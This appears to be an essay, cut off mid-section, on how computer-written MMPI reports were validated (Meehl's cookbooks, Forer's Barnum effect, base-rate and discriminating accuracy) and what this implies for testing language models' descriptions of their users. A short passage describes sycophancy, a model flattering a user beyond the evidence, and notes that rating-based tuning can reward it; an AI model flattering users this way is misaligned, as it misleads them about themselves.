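# What the validation of computer-written psychological reports teaches about testing language models' judgments of their users

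## Computer-written psychological reports and language models' descriptions of users

A computer-based test interpretation is a description of a person that software writes from psychological test scores using fixed rules. American hospitals and psychologists began using these reports in the early 1960s, mostly for one questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), and publishers still sell them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now describe people too. A user assessment is any statement that a language model makes or stores about a user's traits, abilities, character or circumstances.

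Acceptance ratings, in which readers judge a description's accuracy for themselves, are an unreliable test of both computer-written psychological reports and language models' descriptions of users. People readily accept descriptions that would fit almost anybody, as the psychologist Bertram Forer showed in 1949 by giving every student in a class the same sketch, so a high rating may mean very little. Psychologists who studied the computer reports therefore developed stricter tests, which compared real reports with false ones and used independent evidence about the person. Some researchers who study language models have gone back to acceptance ratings alone.

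### From answer sheet to printed narrative

The MMPI consists of 566 items that a person marks true or false. *The Validity of Computer-Based Test Interpretations of the MMPI* (Eyde, Kowal and Fishburne, 1991) lists ten clinical scales in the basic profile, including Depression and Paranoia, and three validity scales, which help show whether the person answered frankly. The scorer converts the raw score on each scale into a T-score, which has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in a reference group, originally Midwestern white adults who took the test before the Second World War. A T-score of 70 is two standard deviations above that mean, and clinicians commonly treat it as the point at which a score may indicate a disorder. They interpret both single high scores and pairs of high scores, called two-point codes. A high score on Depression, for example, suggests that the person is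 pessimistic, irritable and introverted, and has little self-confidence.

Software took over that last step, turning scores into words, at the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota. John Pearson and Wendell Swenson developed the system there in 1962, according to the University of Minnesota's *Highlights in MMPI History* (2022). Patients marked their answers on IBM cards, which a scanner read into the computer. The computer scored the test and printed statements from a library of 62, and the patient's medical consultant received this summary. According to Moreland's *Assessment of Validity in Computer-Based Test Interpretations* (1991), the program printed most of the statements when the score on a single scale exceeded a set value. Moreland's example of a statement is "Mr. Jones reports that he is very anxious." The Mayo developers revised the program often. Their paper *Automation Techniques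 in Personality Assessment*, submitted for publication in 1963, reports a library of over 70 statements and more than 20,000 patients.

Raymond Fowler, a psychologist at the University of Alabama, wrote the first system to come into wide professional use. In 1965 Roche Laboratories set up an institute to sell it by mail across the United States, and over the next 17 years about a quarter of the country's eligible psychiatrists and psychologists used the service. Fowler's reports were more ambitious than Mayo's because they were in connected prose, in the style of an expert consultant writing to a colleague.

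Prose of that kind needed more sentences and more complicated rules. *Comparison of Computer-Derived Personality Profile and Projective Psychological Test Findings* (1965) describes a program for psychiatric inpatients that had 60 statements about specific scales plus "modifier" statements that combined two or more. By 1984 the Caldwell Report, another commercial system, had a library of more than 30,000 sentences, by its author's count. Moreland prints a rule from a later program for screening job applicants. That program prints the comment that a person "may keep problems to himself too much" only if two of the validity scales exceed the third, the third is below 55, four clinical scales are below 65, and at least one of several further conditions holds, the simplest being a score above 69 on the Hysteria scale. Buyers could rarely inspect such rules. Eyde and colleagues complained that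 companies kept them from customers and scholars, but named exceptions, including David Lachar, who published every rule and statement of an MMPI system in 1974.

Reports of this type are still sold. The University of Minnesota's *What is the Minnesota Report?* lists a version for hiring at nuclear power facilities that includes ratings of stress tolerance and addiction potential.

### Rules from statistics and rules from an expert

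Before the first computer system for writing psychological reports existed, Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, argued that counts of past cases should determine which sentence goes with which score. In *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, Meehl (1956) wrote that clinicians usually looked at the profile, thought of similar patients and the research literature, and composed a paragraph. He called this the rule-of-thumb method. In the alternative, the cookbook method, a clerk looks up the profile in a book and copies out the description that best fits earlier patients with the same profile.

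Charles Halbower, a doctoral student at Minnesota, had built a small cookbook with entries for four MMPI profile types. For each type, he took nine patients, and a therapist or other clinician who had not seen the patient's MMPI described each one by sorting 154 statements from least to most characteristic. Halbower averaged the five descriptions that agreed best to make the entry. He then tested the cookbook on new patients by comparing its descriptions with those of each patient's own therapist, who also had not seen the MMPI. For four outpatients, the cookbook's descriptions correlated .78 on average with the therapist's, compared with .48 for clinicians who read the same profiles by rule of thumb. With four hospital inpatients added, none of the clinicians' 25 readings was as valid as the cookbook's. Eight patients are very few, and a therapist's opinion is an imperfect standard, but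 both methods were judged by that same standard.

Meehl anticipated the objection that psychiatric patients might be much alike, and that the cookbook might have succeeded by describing the typical patient for all four profile types. Halbower could check this because four clinicians had also described their idea of the average patient. For the profile type most common among the clinic's therapy cases, their pooled description correlated .74 with the therapist's account, higher than for the clinicians who had read the profile and close to the cookbook's .88. For the other three types, the correlations were only .09, .32 and .31, compared with the cookbook's .69, .84 and .68. So the cookbook did contain information about the individual, or at least about the profile type, but for one of the four types a description of the average patient would have done almost as well.

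Psychologists later published several full cookbooks for the MMPI, but these worked poorly outside the places where they were developed. They defined profile types so strictly that most people's scores matched no entry, even after researchers combined two of the books. The descriptions also became less accurate in populations with different rates of disorder. Fowler responded with what he called the "automated clinician", in which an expert writes the sentences and the rules, relying on research where it exists and otherwise on personal experience. It was a stopgap until better statistics were available. Nearly the whole industry adopted this approach, and in 1991 Moreland could name only two commercial systems with fully statistical rules.

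Unlike the others, Lachar's program for the Personality Inventory for Children bases its statements on data about how often they were true of children with similar scores. Lachar and a colleague collected 322 descriptive items from parents, teachers and clinicians in a study of 431 children and adolescents, and tabulated how often each relevant item was true at each level of each scale. Clinicians reported temper tantrums in 43% of the children overall, in 18% of those with the lowest scores on the Delinquency scale and in 69% of those with the highest. The program mentions tantrums when the score on that scale passes 99. The developer of such a system knows roughly how often a sentence will be right, at least for children like those in the study. An expert's rule or a language model's sentence comes with no such figure, so somebody has to measure its accuracy afterwards.

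### How language models describe their users

Sometimes the user asks for the description. People can ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them, according to OpenAI's current documentation, *Memory in ChatGPT*. OpenAI also offered an optional review of 2025, which *Your Year with ChatGPT* describes as a set of high-level themes from a person's conversations. Anthropic introduced a similar recap for Claude on July 9, 2026, according to its release notes (Anthropic, 2026). The recap covers up to twelve months and, according to Anthropic's *Reflect with Claude*, shows when a person used Claude and for what work. Claude writes it only if the user opens the page. Anthropic also states in its help pages that distressing topics never come first in the recap, a choice about tone that reports to physicians did not require.

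Chatbots also keep some descriptions of users in the background, as stored profiles. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved facts. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced the 2026 version, describes a process that runs between conversations and draws on many past chats to keep a description of the user up to date. Users can read and correct a summary, but OpenAI warns that it omits some of what the system may use. Claude's memory consists of separate topics, which Claude saves during a chat. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists a person's role, projects, working style and the people in their life as typical contents. By default, Claude does not store information about health, religion, politics or similar subjects.

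A language model with a stored profile of a user can assess that user without being asked. In a sample conversation in OpenAI's announcement, a user wants help with a trip to Singapore. ChatGPT's plan mentions in passing that the user dislikes cramped solo seating and has an "unusually strict" requirement for air conditioning. The second remark compares the user with other travelers, but the example contains no data about them.

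People also ask chatbots for verdicts. They share an essay, a business plan or their side of a quarrel and ask whether the work is any good or whether they were in the wrong. Anthropic's recap includes a mild verdict. MacRumors' *Anthropic Adds 'Reflect' Feature to Claude for Tracking Your Usage* (2026) reports that the recap gives examples of how the user works with Claude and suggests improvements under four headings, including delegation and diligence.

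OpenAI has published results from tests of whether ChatGPT's memory system recalls facts, follows stated preferences and takes account of the passage of time. Scores rose between 2025 and 2026 from 67.9% to 82.8% for recall, from 55.3% to 71.3% for preferences and from 52.2% to 75.1% for accuracy over time, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. High scores on these tests don't show that a system judges its users' character accurately.

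The computer-written psychological reports of the 1960s drew on a fixed library of sentences, so a researcher could check one sentence against every patient who had received it. A language model writes new sentences for each user. To test its judgments of users by counting how often a given claim is right, or how many people it fits, a researcher must first decide which differently worded sentences make the same claim.

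Conversations are also less standardized evidence than test answers. Everyone who takes the MMPI answers the same questions, and a T-score compares their answers with those of a reference group. Conversations with a chatbot cover whatever the user wanted help with. Someone who only debugs code reveals little about their temper, and someone who writes only when upset gives an unrepresentative sample. The user also wrote much of the evidence, so a model can produce an impressive description by rewording it.

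Mayo's summaries went to a physician, and Roche's reports went to psychiatrists and psychologists who had other patients to compare. A chatbot's user is both the reader and the customer. They read about themselves, have no other cases to compare, and can switch to another service if the product displeases them. Users can also edit the profile, which lets them correct errors but also delete accurate statements they dislike. After such deletions, the model works from a more flattering profile.

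### Base rates and discriminating accuracy

The base rate of a statement is the share of a population of whom it is true. Meehl used simple algebra to show how much the meaning of a test result depends on the base rate. Suppose a test detects 80% of patients with brain damage and wrongly flags 15% of the rest, in a clinic where one patient in ten has brain damage. Among 1,000 patients, 80 of the 100 with damage test positive, and so do 135 of the 900 without. A positive result is therefore wrong more often than right. In general, if P is the base rate, a positive result is more likely right than wrong only when P/(1 − P) exceeds the false positive rate divided by the detection rate. In this example, the first ratio is 0.11 and the second is 0.19.

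Rare traits thus make a decent test look bad. A worthless description can also look good because the traits it lists are common. Donald Paterson, a colleague of Meehl's at Minnesota, had written a sketch that would suit anyone, with lines such as "You have a tendency to worry at times but not to excess", and had likened the style to that of the showman P. T. Barnum. Meehl proposed the term "Barnum effect" for descriptions that fit a patient because they are trivial. A Barnum statement is a statement about personality that is true of nearly everyone but reads as if it were about one person. Meehl's examples came from the clinic, where writing that a known psychiatric patient has some trouble relating emotionally to others adds little. The same sentence would be more informative about a random passer-by, because a trait's base rate depends on the population.

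A report's accuracy for a person is the share of its statements that are true of that person. Its base-rate accuracy is its expected accuracy for a random other member of the same population, which equals the average of its statements' base rates. Its discriminating accuracy is its accuracy for its subject minus its base-rate accuracy. Moreland takes the phrase "base-rate accuracy" from a 1970 study in which Fowler and two co-authors worried that clinicians might be approving Fowler's own reports for their glittering generalities.

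Suppose a report makes ten statements, all true of its subject. Eight have a base rate of 0.9 and two have a base rate of 0.2. Its accuracy is 1.0. For a random other person the expected accuracy is

(8 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.76,

which leaves a discriminating accuracy of 0.24. The two unusual statements supply 0.16 of that and the eight common ones together only 0.08. If both unusual statements had been false, the report would still have scored 0.8 for accuracy, a respectable figure, with a discriminating accuracy of 0.04.

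Suppose someone who knows nothing about the subject writes a report of ten statements, each with a base rate of 0.9. On average, the report will score 0.9 for its subject and 0.9 for anyone else, a difference of zero. But if the statements hold independently of one another, about 35 people in 100 will find all ten true of themselves, since 0.9 to the tenth power is 0.35. Because these perfect scores are luck, researchers have to estimate discriminating accuracy from many people's reports.

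Even careful statistical rules can produce sentences that add little information. Lachar's program for children prints "impulsive" when the Delinquency score is above 79. Clinicians had described 72% of the children with scores from 80 to 89 as impulsive, and 68% of all the children in the sample. The sentence is therefore usually right for a child in that range, but only four percentage points more often than for a child picked at random from the sample. For tantrums, at scores from 100 to 109, the difference is twenty points.

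### Four faults

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she is a nurse, is studying for an exam and sleeps badly, and then asks what kind of person she is. The reply can go wrong in four ways, and more than one may occur in the same reply.

A language model's description of a user can be generic. For example, "You care deeply about others but sometimes need time to yourself" is a Barnum statement. It fits almost everyone, so its discriminating accuracy is close to zero.

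A model's description of a user can repeat what she said. "You are balancing a demanding caring job with serious study" is true and fits few other people, so it scores well on discriminating accuracy, but she learns nothing from it. The older reports had the same fault. The sentence about Mr. Jones's anxiety repeats what he had marked on the answer sheet. Repetition is harmless in a memory feature, which is meant to recall what users said, but it is misleading when the reply presents it as insight.

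Over-inference occurs when a language model asserts facts about a user that the user's own disclosures do not support. For example, a model might tell a nurse, "You grew up in a family where you had to be the responsible one," when nothing she wrote supports this. She can easily reject a false claim about her childhood, but it is harder for her to judge a claim about her unconscious motives or how she compares with other nurses.

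A description can also be too favorable because of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user beyond what the evidence supports. For example, "Your discipline is exceptional" overstates a trait the user may really have. Few people are exceptionally disciplined, so the statement has a low base rate, and she has every reason to accept it. If testers use her own rating to judge whether the statement is true, they will count the flattery as a correct and unusually specific observation.

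## Accuracy ratings collected without a comparison report

The easiest way to test a description of a person is to ask someone who knows that person, usually the person themselves, how accurate it is. Bertram Forer called this "personal validation" and argued in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949) that it fails whenever the description would fit nearly everyone. Everyone has almost every trait to some degree, so people differ mainly in how strongly they show it. A client who reads that he is self-critical can confirm this from experience, but he doesn't know how self-critical other people are.

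Forer had recently met a nightclub graphologist who wanted to read his handwriting. The graphologist said his clients' agreement with his readings proved that the method worked. Forer answered that a psychologist could do equally well blindfolded, and his experiment tested that claim.

### Forer's classroom and later ones

Forer told the students in his introductory psychology class about his Diagnostic Interest Blank, a test built around the hobbies, reading, job duties and secret hopes of a person's ideal self, and they asked to take it. A week after the 39 students filled it in, he gave each of them a typed personality sketch with the student's name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, most of them from a newsstand astrology book. Forer used a quiz that day as an excuse to seat the students two places apart, so nobody saw a neighbor's copy. The students rated the test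 and the sketch separately from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect), then marked each statement true, false or uncertain.

The students gave the sketch a mean rating of 4.26 and the test 4.31. On average, they marked 10.2 of the 13 statements true. Of the 39 students, 38 agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, but only 18 agreed that their sexual adjustment had caused them problems, and only 12 that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. If the students' own answers are right, the sketch was a little under 80% accurate for the person named on it. Because every student had the same sketch, it was on average exactly as accurate for a random classmate, so its discriminating accuracy was zero.

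The overall ratings were also more generous than the students' own answers justified. Sixteen students gave the sketch a perfect 5, but only two had marked all 13 statements true, so at least 14 gave it a 5 while doubting or rejecting at least one statement. Students' ratings of the test were not significantly related to how many statements they accepted. The most critical student accepted five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a 4. Forer concluded that overall ratings are more misleading than judgments of single statements.

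Three weeks later, after the class had learned of the trick, Forer asked 32 of the students to write down their ratings from memory. Half of the 16 who had given the sketch a 5 now remembered a lower number, and nobody remembered a higher one. Forer attributed this to wounded pride. This is a reason to collect users' ratings at the time rather than survey them afterward.

Many psychologists repeated the demonstration with other tests and got similar results. *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviewed these studies, most of which followed Forer's procedure closely. In one, inexperienced students gave two personality tests to friends and then handed them a ready-made sketch. Three quarters of the friends rated the sketch good or excellent.

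Most participants in this research were students, but Ross Stagner found in 1958 that personnel managers, who use tests at work, accepted a generic sketch as readily as college students and industrial supervisors did. The managers were rating descriptions of themselves, though, and might have been more critical of a report on a job applicant. Some evidence suggests that training makes people more skeptical. In a 1960 experiment that Dickson and Kelly describe, psychiatric residents were less likely than undergraduates to endorse such statements as true of themselves.

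The effect has lasted. In *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect*, Gonthier and Thomassin (2024) gave a fake online test to 2,269 psychology students at Nantes Université in France, across five cohorts, before their first course on psychological measurement. According to The Ghana Report's *Why You Might Not Want to Trust a Personality Test*, the students answered 30 personality items and then rated 20 "life dreams", such as winning the lottery and living forever. The instructions described the test as validated and state of the art. Of the students, 85% rated the test's effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it themselves as psychologists.

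The mean rating at Nantes, 3.59 on a scale from 0 to 5, was lower than the 4.31 that Forer's students gave his test. The two figures come from different tests, countries and instructions, so they are poor evidence that students have become more skeptical. Neither study had a group that took a real test, so nobody can tell whether 3.59 is close to what a good test would have received from the same students or far below it.

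### Clinicians' ratings of reports on their own patients

From the late 1960s, developers of computer-based test interpretations asked the psychiatrists and psychologists who bought them to rate reports on people they were treating. Moreland calls these "customer satisfaction" studies. The clinicians were better able to judge a report's accuracy than Forer's students, and had less reason to feel flattered by it.

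James Webb, Marian Miller and Raymond Fowler used the method on Fowler's own system, which Roche sold by mail. Clinicians marked on a five-point scale how far they agreed with statements about each report. Some statements concerned its accuracy on topics such as the patient's mood, symptoms and family relations. Others concerned whether it contained useless information, left out major symptoms or "pointed out things about the patient I had not noticed previously", and so could have identified a report that was accurate but uninformative. The form also recorded how well the clinician knew the patient, from "very well" to "scarcely at all".

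This questionnaire was much better than a single request for an accuracy score, but the clinicians still had to decide for themselves what counted as useless, with only one report in front of them. Moreland thought the more searching items might have reduced the problem of glittering generalities, but doubted that they had eliminated it. In 1978 James Butcher, who later wrote the Minnesota Report, compared the procedure to a rookie policeman showing a witness one photograph and asking whether this is the culprit, when a competent officer would use a lineup.

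David Lachar's larger 1974 study of his own MMPI system covered 1,410 patients, three quarters of them men and 85% of them in military medical facilities. Clinicians marked each paragraph of a report accurate or inaccurate and rated the whole report on a six-point scale. The paragraph ratings let Lachar identify which paragraphs were rated poorly and for which kinds of patient. Webb could not identify faulty paragraphs because the questions in that study covered whole areas of content.

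But Lachar told the raters to count a paragraph as accurate when they had no information that bore on it. Suppose a clinician can check six of a report's ten paragraphs and finds four of them right. Among the paragraphs checked, the report is 67% accurate. Under Lachar's rule, the four unchecked paragraphs also count as accurate, and the score rises to 80%. Now suppose a second clinician, who has barely met the patient, can check only two paragraphs and finds one right. That clinician's score is 90%. In general, if the rater can check a share *k* of the paragraphs and finds a share *a* of those accurate, the recorded accuracy is

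*ka* + (1 − *k*),

which approaches 100% as *k* approaches zero, however bad the report.

*k* may often have been low, because some raters had spent as little as an hour with the patient and many of the paragraphs would be hard to judge even after much longer. Moreland's examples include the statement that "rationalization and intellectualization are common defense mechanisms", a warning that hostility will probably come out indirectly, and several forecasts of how the patient will respond to treatment, which a clinician would have to wait months to check. Lachar's rule therefore raised the scores of these paragraphs most, and some of the system's most speculative sentences could have appeared to be among its most accurate.

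Other researchers dealt better with raters who didn't know enough to judge. Webb and his colleagues offered a neutral option, and raters used it often, which moved the average toward the middle of the scale instead of the top. In a 1982 comparison of three systems, Catherine Green accepted ratings only from clinicians who had spent at least four hours with the patient. Earlier work by Meehl had indicated that a clinician's view of a client settles at that point.

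An evaluation of a Veterans Administration system shows how answer options can hide a fault. Raters had to choose one of eight labels for each statement, including "correct", "incorrect", "redundant", "don't know" and "base rate", which was meant for statements that would be true of most patients. But such statements are also correct, and raters could choose only one label. They chose "correct" or "incorrect" 91% of the time, so the small number of "base rate" marks is weak evidence of how many statements were generic.

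A 1976 study provides more direct evidence that these ratings were insensitive to what the reports contained. Lachar and two colleagues had clinicians rate two reports on each of their adolescent patients, one that used adult norms to convert the answers into scores and one that used adolescent norms. The two reports often differed radically, as Moreland points out, but their ratings differed only slightly. The small difference favored the adolescent norms, and the researchers concluded that those norms worked better. But two radically different accounts of the same teenager seem unlikely to be almost equally accurate.

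A large sample did not ensure that every paragraph was rated often enough to judge its accuracy. Even with 1,410 patients, 15 of the 40 paragraphs central to Lachar's system received fewer than ten ratings each, and one received none. Most of them were written for rare combinations of scores, though several of the combinations were common in some clinics. In these studies, too, developers often evaluated their own systems. Fowler co-authored the research on his system, and Lachar ran the research on his. In 1984 another developer, Ken Vincent, published a comparison of his own system with Lachar's, in which 13 nurses and a social worker mostly preferred Vincent's. They chose which of two reports was better on consistency, organization, readability and general usefulness, so the result cannot show whether either report was good.

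### The dispute of 1986

These studies were the background to a public argument about whether the industry had validated its products. Joseph Matarazzo, a clinical psychologist, wrote in *Science* in 1983 that only qualified groups should have access to computer reports until research showed that the reports' validity did not depend on the user's training. Matarazzo (1986), in *Computerized Clinical Psychological Test Interpretations*, went further, writing that the reports had not yet met "even the most primitive scientific tests of validation", though they had considerable promise and might one day be fit to use by themselves. For the time being, a clinician trained in their use should treat them as a tool. He also warned that if psychologists did not regulate the reports, legislators and courts would.

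In the subtitle of his article, he called the reports "unvalidated plus all mean and no sigma". The mean is the average score, and sigma is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average. A report that is all mean and no sigma describes the typical person with a given test profile and leaves out how much such people vary. For example, Lachar's program for children prints its sentence about temper tantrums for every child who scores from 100 to 109 on the Delinquency scale. Clinicians had reported no tantrums in 37% of the children who scored in that range, but the report doesn't mention the risk that the sentence is wrong.

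Fowler and Butcher answered in the same journal that year. The title of their reply reversed Matarazzo's phrase, calling his views "all sigma and no meaning". Both had written commercial MMPI systems, so they had a stake in the answer and also knew the research unusually well.

Matarazzo was right to call the reports "unvalidated" if he meant that most of the evidence could not distinguish an informative report from a generic one, but the word was too strong if he meant that nobody had tried to validate them. By 1986, well over a dozen studies had examined MMPI reports, and several used evidence other than the reader's opinion of the report. Most of the customer satisfaction studies, however, had no false report for comparison. The researchers who ran them knew of this weakness. Webb, Miller and Fowler had raised it in 1970, and Butcher's example of the policeman dates from 1978. Many systems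 on the market also had less research behind them than Fowler's or Lachar's, and the psychologist Richard Lanyon had complained in 1984 that a lack of demonstrated validity had become the norm.

The complaint about means is weaker than it sounds, at least as a complaint about accuracy. Halbower's cookbook consisted entirely of averages, yet it was more accurate than the clinicians who interpreted each profile individually. A clinician who tries to capture what is unique about a patient can easily add error. Moreland also considered the validity of clinicians' interpretations so low that a computer report might disagree seriously with one and still be quite valid.

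The missing sigma does affect how a reader uses the report. A trained clinician knows that the tantrum sentence will be wrong for many children and can ask the parents, but an untrained reader may take it as a finding about this child. For that reason, Matarazzo's demand for qualified users made sense even if the reports were, on average, as accurate as those written by psychologists.

### A language model's trait scores

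In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) at the University of Tartu in Estonia asked users to rate how accurately a language model had assessed their personality. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash held 20 short conversations with each participant, four for each of the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The questions did not name the traits. One question for conscientiousness was about something important the participant had to get done that week, and one for neuroticism was about a recent mistake. Each conversation ended when the model had enough material or the participant had sent ten messages. A separate model then read all 20 transcripts and scored the five traits, and the researchers put the scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

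All participants completed a standard 50-item questionnaire on the same traits after the conversations and rated the accuracy of both sets of scores, one trait at a time. The researchers had hoped for 100 participants and ended with 33. The mean accuracy rating was about 4 out of 5 for every trait under both methods, and no difference between the methods was statistically significant. Participants on average called the two methods equally accurate when asked which they preferred overall.

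The scores themselves agreed much less well. Correlations between the model's scores and the questionnaire's ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion, so one set of scores accounts for 14% to 34% of the variation in the other. On agreeableness and extraversion, the average scores also differed by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.002 and p = 0.036). Part of that gap may come from a difference in units, since a 70 from the model need not mean the same as a 70 from the questionnaire. But participants were rating the numbers they saw, and they rated both sets about equally accurate.

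Matšenas and colleagues used a paired t-test and found no significant difference between the average scores for the other three traits. They describe the scores as statistically equivalent, but the test may have had too few participants to detect a difference, as they acknowledge for conscientiousness (p = 0.084). Equal averages can also hide disagreement about individuals. If a model scores half the participants 20 points too high and the other half 20 points too low, its average will still be correct.

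The study collected accuracy ratings as Forer did, but without his deception. Each participant saw only scores meant for them, so the study didn't measure how highly they would have rated the wrong scores. Their ratings of the questionnaire don't show this either, because it was also a real assessment of the same person. Numbers may be even harder to judge than sentences. Someone may know that they are sociable but not whether their extraversion should be 60 or 75, since that depends on how sociable everyone else is, and Forer thought clients could not make that comparison. People who found the questionnaire accurate also tended to find the model accurate, perhaps because some participants were easy to please, or because both methods worked better for some people than for others.

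The correlations are the stronger part of the study. A model that gave everyone the same flattering profile could not have produced them, because scores that do not vary cannot correlate with anything. The correlations are evidence that the conversations contained some information about how participants would describe themselves. The ratings add little to that evidence, but the researchers cite both the correlations and high user acceptance as support for using such assessments in dating, hiring and education.

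### What acceptance ratings measure

A low accuracy rating is more informative than a high one. Readers accept many Barnum statements because they are true, and Dickson and Kelly object to the idea that anyone who accepts one must be gullible. People easily reject specific claims that they know to be false, and few would accept the statement that they have one brown eye and one grey. So when users reject a model's account of their job or their childhood, the developer has probably learned of a real error.

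Accuracy ratings also don't measure how distinctive a description is, but researchers can ask about that separately. In 1977 Roger Greene had students rate a generic sketch for accuracy and for whether it described them as unique individuals. The students rated it accurate but not unique to them, and recognized that it would fit their classmates equally well. Earlier experimenters had found that people thought such a sketch was truer of themselves than of others, so the wording of the question seems to matter. Dickson and Kelly suspected that people don't usually make this distinction unless asked, since they often treat an accurate-sounding sketch as proof that the test works.

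High ratings show that readers were satisfied, which matters because a clinic needs reports that its staff will read and a company needs a product that people will use. But satisfaction depends on the writing as well as the content. In a 1974 study by Linda Chase, clinicians praised the English in one commercial system's reports and complained about the English in another's, but evidence from outside the reports later reversed the ranking of the two systems. Favorable wording also raises ratings.

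Using such ratings to improve a system may therefore make it less informative. Dickson and Kelly warned that clients' praise could reward clinicians more for vague interpretations than for accurate, specific ones. A developer who kept whichever version of a chatbot's user summary scored best with users would face the same problem, because users will sometimes mark down an unusual statement as wrong but will rarely mark down one that fits everyone.

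Moreland, who worked for a company that scored psychological tests, still wanted to keep the ratings. He had tried to validate reports against independent evidence and had come to think that many of the difficulties could not be overcome in practice. He proposed repairing the customer satisfaction study instead. Raters should know the patient, have experience with the system, and be able to mark statements as useless or contradictory. Each rater should also judge a bogus report on the same patient, without knowing which report was which.

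## Experiments on why people accept uninformative descriptions

Forer showed that students would accept a sketch that fitted nearly everyone, but his one demonstration could not show why. Later psychologists gave people bogus reports that were not based on their own data, and varied one feature at a time. If two groups read bogus reports that differ only in the supposed author's name, a difference in their acceptance ratings can't come from information about the readers, because neither report contains any. Such experiments can therefore identify features that would raise the ratings of a chatbot's prose without making it more informative.

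### Favorable wording and common traits

In most experiments, people rate favorable descriptions as more accurate than unfavorable ones. The earliest evidence, from a 1955 study by Norman Sundberg, was indirect. Two judges found five favorable statements for every unfavorable one in the sketches people accepted most, and two for every one in those they accepted least. Dickson and Kelly cite five later studies in which researchers wrote favorable and unfavorable versions in advance, and people accepted the favorable ones more readily. The one exception in their review is a 1973 study that used judges' scores of participants' comments instead of participants' own ratings. That measure may have been too crude. Two later studies repeated the experiment with direct ratings, and participants rated the favorable text higher.

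These experiments changed the sketches' base-rate accuracy as well as their tone. "You are well liked" is probably true of more people than "People tend to avoid you", so making a sketch more favorable usually makes it true of more people. Snyder and Shenkel tried to separate the two in 1976, and Rutledge (1995), in *Students' sophistication level and confidence in testing procedures*, reports that they found no significant effect of favorability on acceptance after controlling for base rates. But if base rates come from people's answers about themselves, some of those people will have claimed a favorable trait because they would like to have it. Controlling for such base rates therefore also removes part of the effect of flattery.

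Poškus (2014), in *A New Way of Looking at the Barnum Effect*, compared favorable statements with middling ones. 243 Lithuanian university students completed a 240-item questionnaire on the Big Five traits. Two or three weeks later, each received a page with their name on it and five statements, one for each trait. For 60 students, every statement was favorable, describing low neuroticism and high scores on the other four traits. For 58, the page described all five traits as average, which Poškus called "universally valid" feedback. Another 64 received statements that contradicted their own scores, and the rest received a genuine report. On a scale from 1 to 7, the median accuracy rating was 6 for both the favorable page and the all-average page, and 5 for the contradictory one.

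The test treats a T-score from 45 to 55 as average. If scores follow a normal curve, only about two people in five fall in that range on any one trait, so each statement on the "universally valid" page was accurate for only a minority of people by the test's scoring rule. Readers accepted the page anyway, probably because a moderate statement is never far wrong. Such a statement therefore has a modest base rate by the scoring rule and a high one by readers' own judgment, and a researcher who reports base rates needs to say which was used. The contradictory page was often only slightly wrong, because a student just above average on a trait received the statement for low scorers. This may help explain the median of 5.

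### The claim that a text is personal

In 1972 Snyder and Larson gave people a generic sketch, telling one group that it had been written specifically for them and another that it was generally true of people. The first group rated it as more accurate. Dickson and Kelly count six later papers with the same result and two without a significant effect. In one of the two, Hinrichsen and Bradley used four tests and found a slight preference for the "for you" version with three and the reverse with the fourth. They had matched participants on their prior opinion of psychological tests, which may explain the difference.

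A chatbot makes this claim whenever it introduces a description as a summary of the user's conversations. The claim may be true, and real personalization can affect users too. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people discussed relationship advice with a language model over repeated sessions. They rated models with information about them, from memory or a survey, as more personalized than a control model, by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that personalizing an AI system's advice to participants' contexts changed their decisions. It also raised their sense of having been influenced, from 4.46 to 5.20, but had no significant effect on seven other measures of how they saw the system.

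Neither result isolates the effect of the claim. That would require an experiment in which some participants receive a personalized text and others a generic one, and half of each group are led to believe that the text is personal.

### Prestige, computers and AI

The supposed source of a description has had little effect on how readily people accept it. In Snyder and Larson's experiment, two groups of 20 gave the same mean rating, 4.6, although one group believed that a graduate student had interpreted their test and the other believed that a clinical psychologist had. Snyder, Larsen and Bloom (1976), in *Acceptance of general personality interpretations*, found no difference between a sketch supposedly based on psychological tests, on handwriting or on astrology. The following year, Collins, Dmitruk and Ranney gave 13 people a satirical personality test and 16 people a valid one. The first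 group rated their sketch 3.84 and the second rated theirs 4.06, which were not significantly different.

An assessor's status may matter more when the description is unfavorable. In a 1976 experiment by Halperin and colleagues, people accepted favorable descriptions from a low-status assessor more readily than unfavorable ones, but they accepted both from a high-status assessor. If this result holds for chatbots, users who regard a chatbot as an expert might accept unfounded criticism from it as well as unfounded praise.

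In 1984, Baillargeon and Danis tested whether a computer had that kind of status. Participants received a favorable or unfavorable text, either printed by a computer or handwritten. The researchers expected the computer's prestige to make the unfavorable text more acceptable, but found no evidence that it did. According to Dickson and Kelly, the published article does not report the means, so readers cannot judge the trend. Snyder and Larson had also compared printouts with handwriting and found only a slight, nonsignificant preference for the computer. Orpen and Jamotte (1975) reported no significant difference either. Dickson and Kelly give the means from that study as 3.48 for a computer, 3.48 for a psychologist and 2.37 for a fellow student, with 29 people in each group. A gap of more than a point would almost certainly have been significant in groups of that size, so the 2.37 is probably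 a misprint.

Rutledge's own experiment varied both source and favorability. Thirty-five students in Alaska were told that a clinician with a master's degree, a clinical psychologist with a doctorate, or a computer would interpret their questionnaires. Varying the source made sense because the students trusted the three differently, rating their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10 at 7.2 for the psychologist, 5.5 for the other clinician and 4.9 for the computer. Each student then received either Forer's sketch or a more favorable version of it, and rated how accurate it was and how uniquely it described them.

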